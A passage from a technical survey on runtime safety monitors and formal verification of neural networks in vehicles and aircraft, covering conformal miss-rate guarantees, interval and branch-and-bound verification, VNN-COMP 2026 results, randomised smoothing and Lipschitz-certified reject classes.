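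Terrosi and colleagues found that further training of the driving network could reduce the monitor's coverage. In some cases, training made the network safer on its own but made the car with the monitor less safe. This can happen when the network learns to handle mainly the hazards that the monitor already handles well. The invented figures below illustrate the effect, assuming that the monitor prevents 99 percent of crashes from easy hazards and 20 percent from hard ones.

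| Per million km | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 90 | 10 |
| Hard hazards | 10 | 12 |
| Crashes without the monitor | 100 | 22 |
| Crashes with the monitor | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Monitor's coverage | 91% | 56% |

An engineer who still assumed 91 percent coverage would predict about two crashes per million kilometres after training, a fifth of the true number. Coverage can fall without the car becoming less safe. If hard hazards had stayed at 10, coverage would have fallen to about 60 percent, but crashes would have dropped slightly, to 8.1.

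The experiment used a basic simulated car and a driving network at an early stage of training, and it left out accidents caused by unnecessary braking. It shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it would occur in a commercial vehicle.

This monitor's loss of coverage is also weak evidence against data-based monitors in particular. The monitor had its own sensor, so shared training images cannot explain the loss. A monitor built from a physical model could lose coverage in the same way, because retraining the component changes the mix of hazards that any monitor must detect.

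### A guaranteed miss rate from recorded failures

Conformal calibration turns any monitor's score into an alarm rule with a bounded miss rate. It does not require an accurate monitor or any knowledge of how the network works. Dario and colleagues cite earlier applications to perception, including runway detection and railway signals. The 2023 *Runtime Verification* conference proceedings include a tutorial by Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti on predictive monitors with conformal guarantees.

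To calibrate a warning system, an engineer collects $n$ cases in which the component failed and records the monitor's score for each, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest,

$$s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)},$$

and sets the monitor to raise an alarm whenever a score is at least $s_{(k)}$. The monitor then misses a new failure only if its score is below $s_{(k)}$.

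Suppose that the new failure is of the same kind as the recorded ones, so that its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. If there are no ties, the score is below $s_{(k)}$ exactly when it is among the $k$ lowest of the $n+1$. Therefore

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Ties can only lower this probability, so $k/(n+1)$ is an upper bound in general.

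With 99 recorded failures, the new score can rank in any of 100 places. If the alarm starts at the fifth-lowest recorded score, the chance of a miss is at most 5 percent. Starting at the lowest score lowers that limit to 1 percent, the strongest useful guarantee possible with 99 failures. A guarantee of 0.1 percent requires 999 failures. As with direct tests, collecting failures takes longest when the component rarely errs.

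The conformal figure takes only 99 failures, while a direct test of a 1 percent miss rate takes 299 caught errors, but the conformal figure is an average over all the sets of 99 failures that the engineer might have collected. When the alarm starts at the lowest score, there is a 37 percent chance ($0.99^{99}$) that this score is too high and the true miss rate exceeds 1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that this particular threshold misses no more than 1 percent, the engineer needs 299 failures, as in the direct test.

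The guarantee also places no limit on false alarms. A monitor that gave random scores could meet the 5 percent bound by rejecting about 95 percent of all outputs. The softmax score did much better than random in recent tests, but under the earlier bell-curve approximation, a 5 percent miss rate would still mean rejecting about 58 percent of correct answers. The bound also applies to failures as a whole, so the permitted misses could all involve pedestrians at night. To prevent this, engineers would have to calibrate the monitor separately for pedestrians at night, using enough failures of that kind.

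The derivation depends on exchangeability, meaning that the recorded failures and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same conditions. It generally fails if the 99 recorded failures come from a few runways in summer and the new one occurs at a different runway in winter.

Suppose that a monitor calibrated for a 5 percent miss rate misses half of all failures in snow, where they receive lower scores. If a fifth of failures now occur in snow, the overall miss rate is

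$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14,$$

nearly three times the promised figure. Retraining the component can also break exchangeability, as it changes which failures remain. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, failures recorded from an early version of the driving network would not have represented those of a later one.

Adaptive versions of the method drop the assumption about order and adjust the threshold as failures occur. Let $t_j$ be the threshold when failure $j$ occurs, $a$ the target miss rate, and $m_j$ equal to 1 if the monitor misses that failure and 0 if it catches it. A simple rule is

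$$t_{j+1} = t_j + \eta\,(a - m_j),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the threshold, which makes alarms more frequent, and each caught failure raises it slightly. Adding up the changes over $T$ failures gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} m_j \;=\; a - \frac{t_{T+1}-t_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

If scores and the initial threshold lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can end at most $1+\eta$ from where it started. The observed miss rate therefore differs from the target by no more than $(1+\eta)/(\eta T)$, however the conditions change. With a target of 5 percent and $\eta = 0.05$, the miss rate over 1,000 failures lies between 2.9 and 7.1 percent.

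This guarantee applies over the long run. If snow suddenly lowers the scores of failures from above 0.6 to just above 0.2 while the threshold is at 0.6, the monitor misses nine failures in a row before the threshold has fallen far enough to catch them. The rule also requires someone to identify every failure afterwards, including those the monitor accepted. That is realistic for a warehouse robot that sometimes puts parcels in the wrong bin, but an aircraft cannot rely on a series of missed runway errors to adjust its alarm.

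### Limits that are proven and limits that depend on the application

The learnability theorems show that familiar examples alone cannot produce a detector that works against every unfamiliar distribution. But recorded failures can be used to bound a monitor's miss rate when new failures are exchangeable with them. The third premise is therefore too broad if it means that no monitor made from data can have a guarantee.

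The evidence for the other weaknesses is empirical. Particular experiments have shown overlapping activations and falling coverage, and a different network, sensor or training set might reduce either problem. Monitors focus on unfamiliar inputs mostly because developers chose that goal, and developers can change it wherever they have labelled errors.

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on the application. A warehouse sorting robot works in stable conditions, its mistakes do little harm, and it soon produces hundreds of labelled failures, so a calibrated monitor may be all it needs. An aircraft's landing system has few recorded failures and operates in changing weather, and learning from failures its monitor missed would be too dangerous. For such a system, the shortfall does come largely from learning from data, because the available data leave out much of what the monitor will face.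 A model-based monitor can help only if engineers know something about those conditions that the data do not contain, such as the shape of the runway or the limits of the aircraft's motion.

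## What formal verification of a neural network proves

Formal verification lets engineers use this kind of knowledge before deployment. They write down a property that must hold, and a program called a verifier tries to prove it for every case in a stated set, including cases nobody has recorded. The proof can cover the network alone or the network together with a model of the vehicle it controls.

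### Local robustness as a formula

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. Let $x^*$ be the input, $y$ the class that the network assigns to it, and $f_i(x)$ the network's score for class $i$. In the formulation that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use, the network is robust at $x^*$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

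$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 255, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ lets every pixel become one level brighter or darker, in any combination. The robustness radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the formula holds.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a true property, but it is usually much faster than a complete one.

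### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show where an incomplete verifier loses precision. It has two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5).$$

ReLU, the most common non-linear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network chooses class A if the margin $h_1 - h_2$ is positive and class B if it is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.2), $h_1$ is 0.3 and $h_2$ is 0.2, so the margin is 0.1 and the network chooses A.

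Close to this input, both neurons stay positive and ReLU changes nothing. The margin is therefore

$$(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) = 0.5 - 2x_2.$$

The first input cancels out. The margin reaches zero when $x_2$ rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so the exact robustness radius is 0.05.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest incomplete method, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron separately. If each input can change by $\varepsilon$, then $h_1$ is at least $0.3 - 2\varepsilon$ and $h_2$ is at most $0.2 + 2\varepsilon$. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives a margin of at least $0.1 - 4\varepsilon$, which falls to zero at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, half the true radius.

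Both neuron bounds are correct, but no input reaches both, because $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1$ is smallest and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1$ is largest. The method misses this because the intervals it computes for each neuron don't record that both neurons depend on the same $x_1$.

| Distance $\varepsilon$ | True lowest margin | Interval bound | Answer from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | robust |
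| 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.02 | unknown |
| 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.14 | unknown |

At 0.03 the network is robust and at 0.06 it is not, but the method gives the same answer for both.

One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of intervals. A verifier that keeps $h_1$ as $x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2$ as $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ finds the exact radius here, because $x_1$ cancels. The method loses some precision when a neuron may be either on (positive) or off (zero) within the region, because the verifier then has to enclose the bent ReLU function between straight lines.

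### Complete verifiers and their cost

Another remedy is to divide the region and bound each part. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0.5 gives two halves, and interval bounds prove a margin of at least 0.01 in each, which verifies the whole region. The number of parts needed grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ approaches the true radius. At 0.045 the range of $x_1$ needs ten parts for a positive bound, and at 0.049 it needs fifty.

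Splitting the inputs is impractical for an image with thousands of pixel values, so most complete verifiers split on neurons. At a distance of 0.2 in the small network, $x_1 - x_2$ can range from −0.1 to 0.7, so the first neuron may be on or off, and the verifier checks each case separately. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is a linear function and the question is easy to answer.

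*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, branch and bound. The verifier splits the problem into cases by fixing a neuron's state, then computes bounds for each case. It drops a case if the bounds rule out a violation. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the case again by fixing another neuron. When no cases remain, it has proved the property.

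Checking every case always gives an answer, given enough time. But a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ cases, about $10^{90}$. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. The verifier depends on good bounds to discard nearly all of the cases early. If a complete verifier runs out of time, it is no more informative than an incomplete one.

To find a robustness radius, an engineer has to attempt such a proof at one distance after another. Elsaleh and colleagues save work by storing combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. These can be reused because a combination that is impossible within one distance is also impossible within any smaller one. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster, but it does not change how verification time grows.

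### Proofs about a vehicle in motion

Local robustness concerns a single output of the network. When a network controls a vehicle, each output moves the vehicle, which changes the next input. Closed-loop verification therefore computes every state the vehicle can reach and checks that none is unsafe.

Take an invented controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Let $p_t$ be the aircraft's distance from the line in metres after $t$ seconds, negative to the left and positive to the right. Each second, the network moves the aircraft sideways by $u(p_t)$ and the wind moves it by $d_t$:

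$$p_{t+1} = p_t + u(p_t) + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 0.1.$$

Suppose a verifier has proved that $u(p)$ always lies within 0.2 of $-0.5p$ for every $p$ between −3 and 3. The controller then removes about half of the deviation each second, and

$$|p_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|p_t| + 0.3.$$

An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line is within 1.3 metres after one second, 0.95 after two and 0.78 after three. This bound approaches 0.6 metres. If the edge of the taxiway is 5 metres from the line, the aircraft never reaches it. An aircraft inside the 2-metre band can only move to another point inside it, so we don't need to compute further steps. Engineers call such a set of states forward invariant.

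Careless bounds can make this proof fail, just as in the two-neuron network. Treating a position between −2 and 2 and a correction between −1.2 and 1.2 as unrelated would give a bound of 3.3 metres from the line after one second. The bound would keep growing even though the real aircraft is moving back to the centre. Much of the work in closed-loop tools is tracking how position and correction depend on each other.

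VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes a taxiing network with a property of this form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the real controller works from camera images. Researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier must show that the steering output stays within a stated distance of a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, proving 59 of the bounds and finding a counterexample to one. Each bound covers one region of states, so a closed-loop proof still requires combining the bounds with the aircraft's motion.

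A different kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must fall at every step. If the verifier shows that the function falls everywhere in a ring of states around the target, a vehicle inside the ring cannot leave. The 2026 competition had 80 such problems for a controller of a simplified quadrotor drone. Two tools settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool proved any.

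### What current tools can handle

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear formulas with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results for six groups of questions. The undecided cases were calculated from the published counts, and the time limits for the taxiing controller and VGG-16 are averages.

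| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 8 minutes |
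| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |

Verification has become much faster on small networks. Checking the ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. α,β-CROWN now proves many of these properties in about two seconds. Most of its proofs for the TinyImageNet classifier took 25 to 40 seconds, which is fast enough for checks before deployment but far too slow to check each frame on the road.

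The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved every property for it, but some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained open because their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The road-sign classifiers store most of their internal numbers as +1 or −1 to save computing power. No tool proved any robustness property for them, even though two of the three classify over 95 percent of German signs correctly.

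Formal verification tools can now handle simplified object detectors. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of one such detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each property required that the detector still detect the right object at least once after any small change to the image. This would not be enough for a landing aircraft, because the position of the rectangle drawn around the object also matters.

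These counts do not measure how robust networks usually are, since contributors picked the questions and often left out the easy ones. A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, the collection of everyday photographs from the 2021 benchmark, one network classified 83.5 percent of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. For a version trained for $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Ordinary training gives well over 90 percent accuracy on these photographs, so training for provable robustness still lowers accuracy considerably.

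A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 percent, but the verifier proved robustness for a smaller share of the images, 60.3 percent. It timed out on another 14.3 percent after 1,000 seconds each, which used almost 17 days of computing. Because those images remain undecided, the figures don't show which of the two networks is more robust.

### Pedestrians have no formula

Engineers would like to prove that a camera network's answer is right on every image, which would mean that the model scope includes every possible input. A verifier cannot attempt this because it has the network's function $f$ but no formula for the true answer $\Omega$. Objects such as runways and pedestrians are hard to define in pixel values.

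In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) see the lack of a stated requirement to check as the reason for data-based monitors, which compare new data with old data instead.

Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on two human judgements. A person has labelled $x^*$, and everyone accepts that a tiny change to the image does not turn a pedestrian into something else. The second judgement holds only when $\varepsilon$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, some images within that distance of $x^*$ show a different object, and a network that gave them the same label as $x^*$ would be wrong.

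Local proofs also cover only small regions around the inputs that someone checked. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a proof at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ covers up to $3^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{1466}$, far more than any test could. That is still a tiny share of the $10^{7398}$ or so possible images of that size, and the next frame from a moving camera will almost certainly differ from every checked image by more than one brightness level in some pixel. Certified accuracy on a test set can support a statistical prediction about new images, but that prediction, like any based on test results, depends on the test images being representative. If the network is small enough, an engineer can avoid this dependence by running the verifier on the live input.

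Researchers have found partial substitutes for the missing formula. One is to have a network generate the images, so that the true answer is an input to the generator. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator produces an image of a vehicle ahead at a specified distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. A verifier can then check whether the estimate is close to the specified distance. α,β-CROWN proved that it was in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. However, a counterexample may result from an error in either network, and a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may differ from real images with fog or dirt.

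A second substitute uses geometry. From a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room, researchers computed how each pixel would change if a robot's camera moved slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 classifications stable. The movements were about 0.00025 of a degree or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 30 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

### Assumptions about the world and the computer

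A closed-loop proof needs a model of everything outside the network. In the taxiing example, the proof assumes that the aircraft starts within 2 metres of the line, that the equation of motion is right, and that the wind moves the aircraft by at most 0.1 metres per second. If gusts can move it by 1.5 metres per second, the bound on its distance from the line rises to 2.7 metres after one second and 3.05 after two. The aircraft may then be outside the 3-metre range in which the network's output has been bounded, so the proof no longer applies, although the aircraft may still be safe.

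Real proofs have similar gaps. In the 2026 competition, the drone's motion is computed by another small neural network, which researchers trained to imitate the physical equations of a quadrotor because ReLU networks are easier to verify. The 68 proofs hold for this simulated drone. To extend them to a physical drone, someone would have to bound the difference between the network and the equations, and then between the equations and the physical drone.

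Verification also assumes that the computer's arithmetic matches the verifier's model of it. Most verifiers model a network with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after each operation and may add numbers in a different order on different hardware. In ordinary double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can give 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one, and they used specially built networks to get wrong results from every verifier they tested. If nobody has tampered with the network, the differences are usually tiny, and requiring a margin well above the rounding error should deal with most of them. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, for which engineers can bound the rounding error.

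This problem also arose in the competition. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, answering every question. Two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably because the organisers credit a counterexample that violates the property to within 0.0001, but don't penalise a tool that proves the property holds.

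Verifiers are programs, so they can also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples and ones that failed the check. One tool claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while no other tool managed more than 123. This may be a real advance, but the set had almost no properties with known counterexamples left, so a faulty tool that called everything safe would have scored just as well. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that an independent program can check.

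### Small controllers

The objection about missing formulas is much weaker for networks whose inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu networks, which advise a pilot how to turn to avoid another aircraft, have five inputs that describe the two aircraft. Engineers can state a range for each input and what the advice must satisfy throughout those ranges. A proof then covers every situation within them and needs no labelled examples. The ten properties written for these networks are requirements that people understand, though they don't completely describe good collision avoidance.

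Some proofs cover the entire state space. Another group of questions in the 2026 competition covered control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. For all states within the stated bounds, the verifier had to prove or disprove that a set of states contains no unsafe state and is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it. Three tools settled all 12 questions, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. For tasks of this size, a developer can fully specify safety and get a definite answer.

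Collins Aerospace contributed maintenance networks of up to 262,000 parameters that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Nobody can write a formula for the correct lifetime, but engineers can require the estimate to move in the right direction as sensor readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks, 45 with proofs and 17 with counterexamples.

A verified controller's safety also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the taxiing aircraft estimates its position with a camera, an error of up to 1 metre can change the correction by another 0.5 metres. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line is then within 1.8 metres a second later, so the 2-metre band is still forward invariant. With an error of 2 metres, the estimate could be as much as 4 metres from the line, where the controller's output has no proven bound. The proof therefore gives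 a specific accuracy requirement for the camera network, an error of at most 1 metre. Tests and monitors have to check whether the network meets it on a given day.

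## Robustness checks at run time and in building the monitor

Engineers can use robustness proofs in a monitor in two ways. They can run a verifier on each image as it arrives, so that the proof covers the exact input the network is processing. They can also run the verifier beforehand on the training images to decide which activations the monitor should accept. Only the first method requires computing time for proofs during operation.

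### Measuring the robustness radius of each image

Liu and colleagues, who proposed rejecting images with a small robustness radius, find the radius by binary search. For a given distance $\delta$, their verifier tries to prove that no pixel change up to $\delta$ alters the network's answer. The search starts with the range from 0 to 0.256, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and tries the midpoint, 0.128. If the proof succeeds, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Eight halvings narrow the range to a width of 0.001. A monitor with a fixed threshold doesn't need the search, because one proof attempt at the threshold determines whether to accept the image.

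Liu and colleagues first tried this on a network of about 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. With a complete verifier, each attempt took 11 seconds on average, so a full search took about a minute and a half. An incomplete verifier needed less than a second per attempt. The radius it proved was between 44 and 100 percent of the exact radius, excluding images for which it could prove none.

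They then tested a larger digit classifier, for which the complete verifier had produced no exact radii after several days. The approximate radii still separated correct answers from errors fairly well. The table gives results for the first 100 correctly classified and the first 100 misclassified digits.

| Rejection threshold | Correct answers rejected | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% |
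| 0.010 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.012 | 8% | 89% |
| 0.016 | 24% | 100% |

The radius check detects errors well on this easy digit task. The network gets 98.62 percent of digits right, so it would make 138 errors over 10,000 digits. The 0.01 threshold would catch about 104 of them and reject about 296 correct answers. The 2018 on/off monitor, at its strictest setting and on a different digit classifier, caught a slightly smaller share of errors and raised nearly twice as many alarms.

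It worked less well on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where the network was only 73.66 percent accurate. In a sample of ten images of each kind, the average radius was 0.0017 for correct answers and 0.0009 for errors. The average was also 0.0017 for images altered by the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. No threshold could separate these attacked images from correctly classified ones.

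Liu and colleagues blame the network's low accuracy. The attack's fixed step size may also be responsible, since it can carry an image well past the boundary between two classes. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change leave the image just across the boundary, and the radius check caught those easily. An attacker who knows about the check could therefore aim for a wrong answer with a large radius. To make such an attack harder, Liu and colleagues also test whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a bell curve. On 9 of their 34 networks, however, even the radii of correctly classified inputs did not follow one.

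The approximate check took at least 1.7 seconds per attempt on the CIFAR-10 networks. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 50 metres in that time. The software ran on an ordinary desktop processor, so better hardware would make the check faster. For large networks, however, verifiers are still either slow or imprecise, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

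### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing obtains a radius without analysing the network's inner structure, so it works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, run each copy through the network $f$, and take the most common answer. In the ideal case of unlimited copies, this defines a new classifier,

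$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. If the winning class gets a share of at least $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Cohen and colleagues set $p_B = 1-p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

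This radius uses a different distance from the one in Liu and colleagues' check. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

The formula works because moving the image by $\delta$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the winning class from the rest. The winner's share then falls to

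$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99 percent of the votes, the radius is 1.16. If someone moves the image by 0.5, the winner still has at least 91 percent.

Nobody can compute the true shares, so the program counts votes and calculates a lower limit for $p_A$. Proving a large radius therefore takes many copies. At 99.9 percent confidence, a unanimous vote proves a radius of $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies, $2.7\sigma$ with 2,000 and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

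The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to the original network, so the vehicle has to act on the result of the vote. The original network also has to learn to classify noisy images, which reduces accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed ImageNet classifier classified 57 percent of photographs correctly, and 37 percent of photographs were both correctly classified and certified at radius 1.

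A monitor can skip the radius and reject an image when the vote is too close. With 100 copies and weaker noise, this took 0.15 seconds per photograph and rejected 12 percent of the photographs. Monte Carlo dropout also looks for disagreement between several runs, but the voting check limits the chance of returning an answer that differs from that of $g$.

The number of copies is still the main obstacle. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) says that the amount of computation limits the use of smoothing with large datasets and networks. *RRISE* (2026) adds that methods which use fewer copies on easy images still need noisy runs for every image, so smoothing remains hard to use where answers must come quickly.

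*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes replacing most of the certification with a learned shortcut, which approves an image if the network's score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the method first runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. The shortcut can wrongly approve only images that the certificate does not cover, so the method uses the lowest threshold at which the shortcut rarely approves such images. The method belongs to the same family as conformal calibration. In the main tests, it guarantees that, on average, at most 5 percent of future images will pass the check even though a small change has flipped the network's answer.

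That is a much weaker guarantee than a certificate for the individual image. It can fail for particular classes, and it depends on new images, before any tampering, resembling the calibration images. With 500 calibration images, the formula cannot give a limit below about 0.2 percent. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. In a safety monitor, it would bring back the dependence on representative data that the proof was supposed to remove.

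### Networks with a reject class

Engineers can also design the network so that its robustness is easy to calculate. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use Lipschitz constants. If a class score has Lipschitz constant $K$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes that score by at most $Kr$. Leino and colleagues add one more output to the network, for rejection. When class $j$ has the highest ordinary score, the rejection score is

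$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\big[f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The score $f_\bot$ is the highest that any rival class could have, relative to the winning class, if the rival's score rose and the winner's score fell as much as their constants allow within distance $\varepsilon$. If the winner scores higher than $f_\bot$, no change to the image within $\varepsilon$ can alter the network's answer. Otherwise, the network rejects the image.

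Suppose a sign reader scores "30 km/h" at 6.0 and the next-highest class, "80 km/h", at 4.5, and both constants are 2. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the rejection score is $4.5 + 4 \times 0.2 = 5.3$, so the network outputs "30 km/h". For $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it is 6.1, so the network rejects the image.

Leino and colleagues bound the constants by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. In an ordinary network the product can reach the millions, which reduces every certified radius to almost nothing. They therefore include the reject class in training. It is never the correct label, so training penalises the network for each image it cannot certify. This lowered the bound for their CIFAR-10 network to 15.8. The constants don't change after training, so the check adds almost no time in operation. In their timing test on CIFAR-10, certification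 took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomised smoothing.

Their network was less accurate as a result, classifying 77.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It both classified correctly and certified 58.4 percent of the images at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since raised these figures to 92.7 and 81.7 percent with a much larger network and extra synthetic training images. It builds the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input but never stretch it. Each layer's constant is then 1, so multiplying the constants no longer inflates the bound.

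*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the approach beyond single labels to networks that assign a class to every pixel. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such designs, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) report that a certificate requires a single run of the network.

On the larger photographs of ImageNet, smoothing still gives better accuracy. The table compares the methods at a radius of about 0.14.

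| Method | Network runs per image | Correct and certified | What the approval guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 56.1% | stability of this answer, with high probability |
| Calibrated shortcut, ResNet-50 | 51 | 48.5% | a limited rate of false approvals, on average |
| Lipschitz bound, LipNeXt | 1 | 41.2% | stability of this answer |

The shortcut needs one run for its check and 50 for the vote that produces the answer. LipNeXt needs one run in total, but it has 2 billion parameters, roughly 80 times as many as ResNet-50, so each run takes more computation. It classified 57.0 percent of photographs correctly without the check. A monitor that required the certificate would therefore reject more than a quarter of LipNeXt's correct answers. At radius 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, it would reject almost half.

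These radii are also very small in practice. Raising every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5. That is more than ten times the radius in the table, yet no driver would notice the change. Dusk, fog and even faint sensor noise can easily take an image outside the certified region, where the network may still answer correctly but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

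### A stable answer can be wrong

Suppose that dirt has made the 3 on a 30 km/h sign look like an 8, and the network reads "80" with a wide margin. The verifier proves that no small change to the image alters this answer, so the monitor accepts it. But the sign still means 30 in all the slightly changed images, so the verifier has proved that the network gives the same wrong answer on every one of them. The monitor would also reject a correctly read sign if patchy shade made its margin narrow.

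A certificate at image $x$ shows that $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ within the radius. Correctness means $f(x) = \Omega(x)$, where $\Omega$ gives the true answer. To get from one to the other, an engineer needs some image $x_0$ within the radius that shows the same object and that the network classifies correctly. Then

$$f(x) = f(x_0) = \Omega(x_0) = \Omega(x).$$

This argument works against tampering. Suppose the camera captures $x_0$ and an attacker changes it slightly to $x$ before the network receives it. A certificate at $x$ also covers $x_0$, so the network gives the same answer for both images. The certificate therefore rules out small, deliberate changes as the cause of an error, but it doesn't help with errors the network would have made anyway.

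Certified answers are often wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues report how many ImageNet photographs smoothing certified, and how many of those it also classified correctly. The difference is the number it certified but misclassified.

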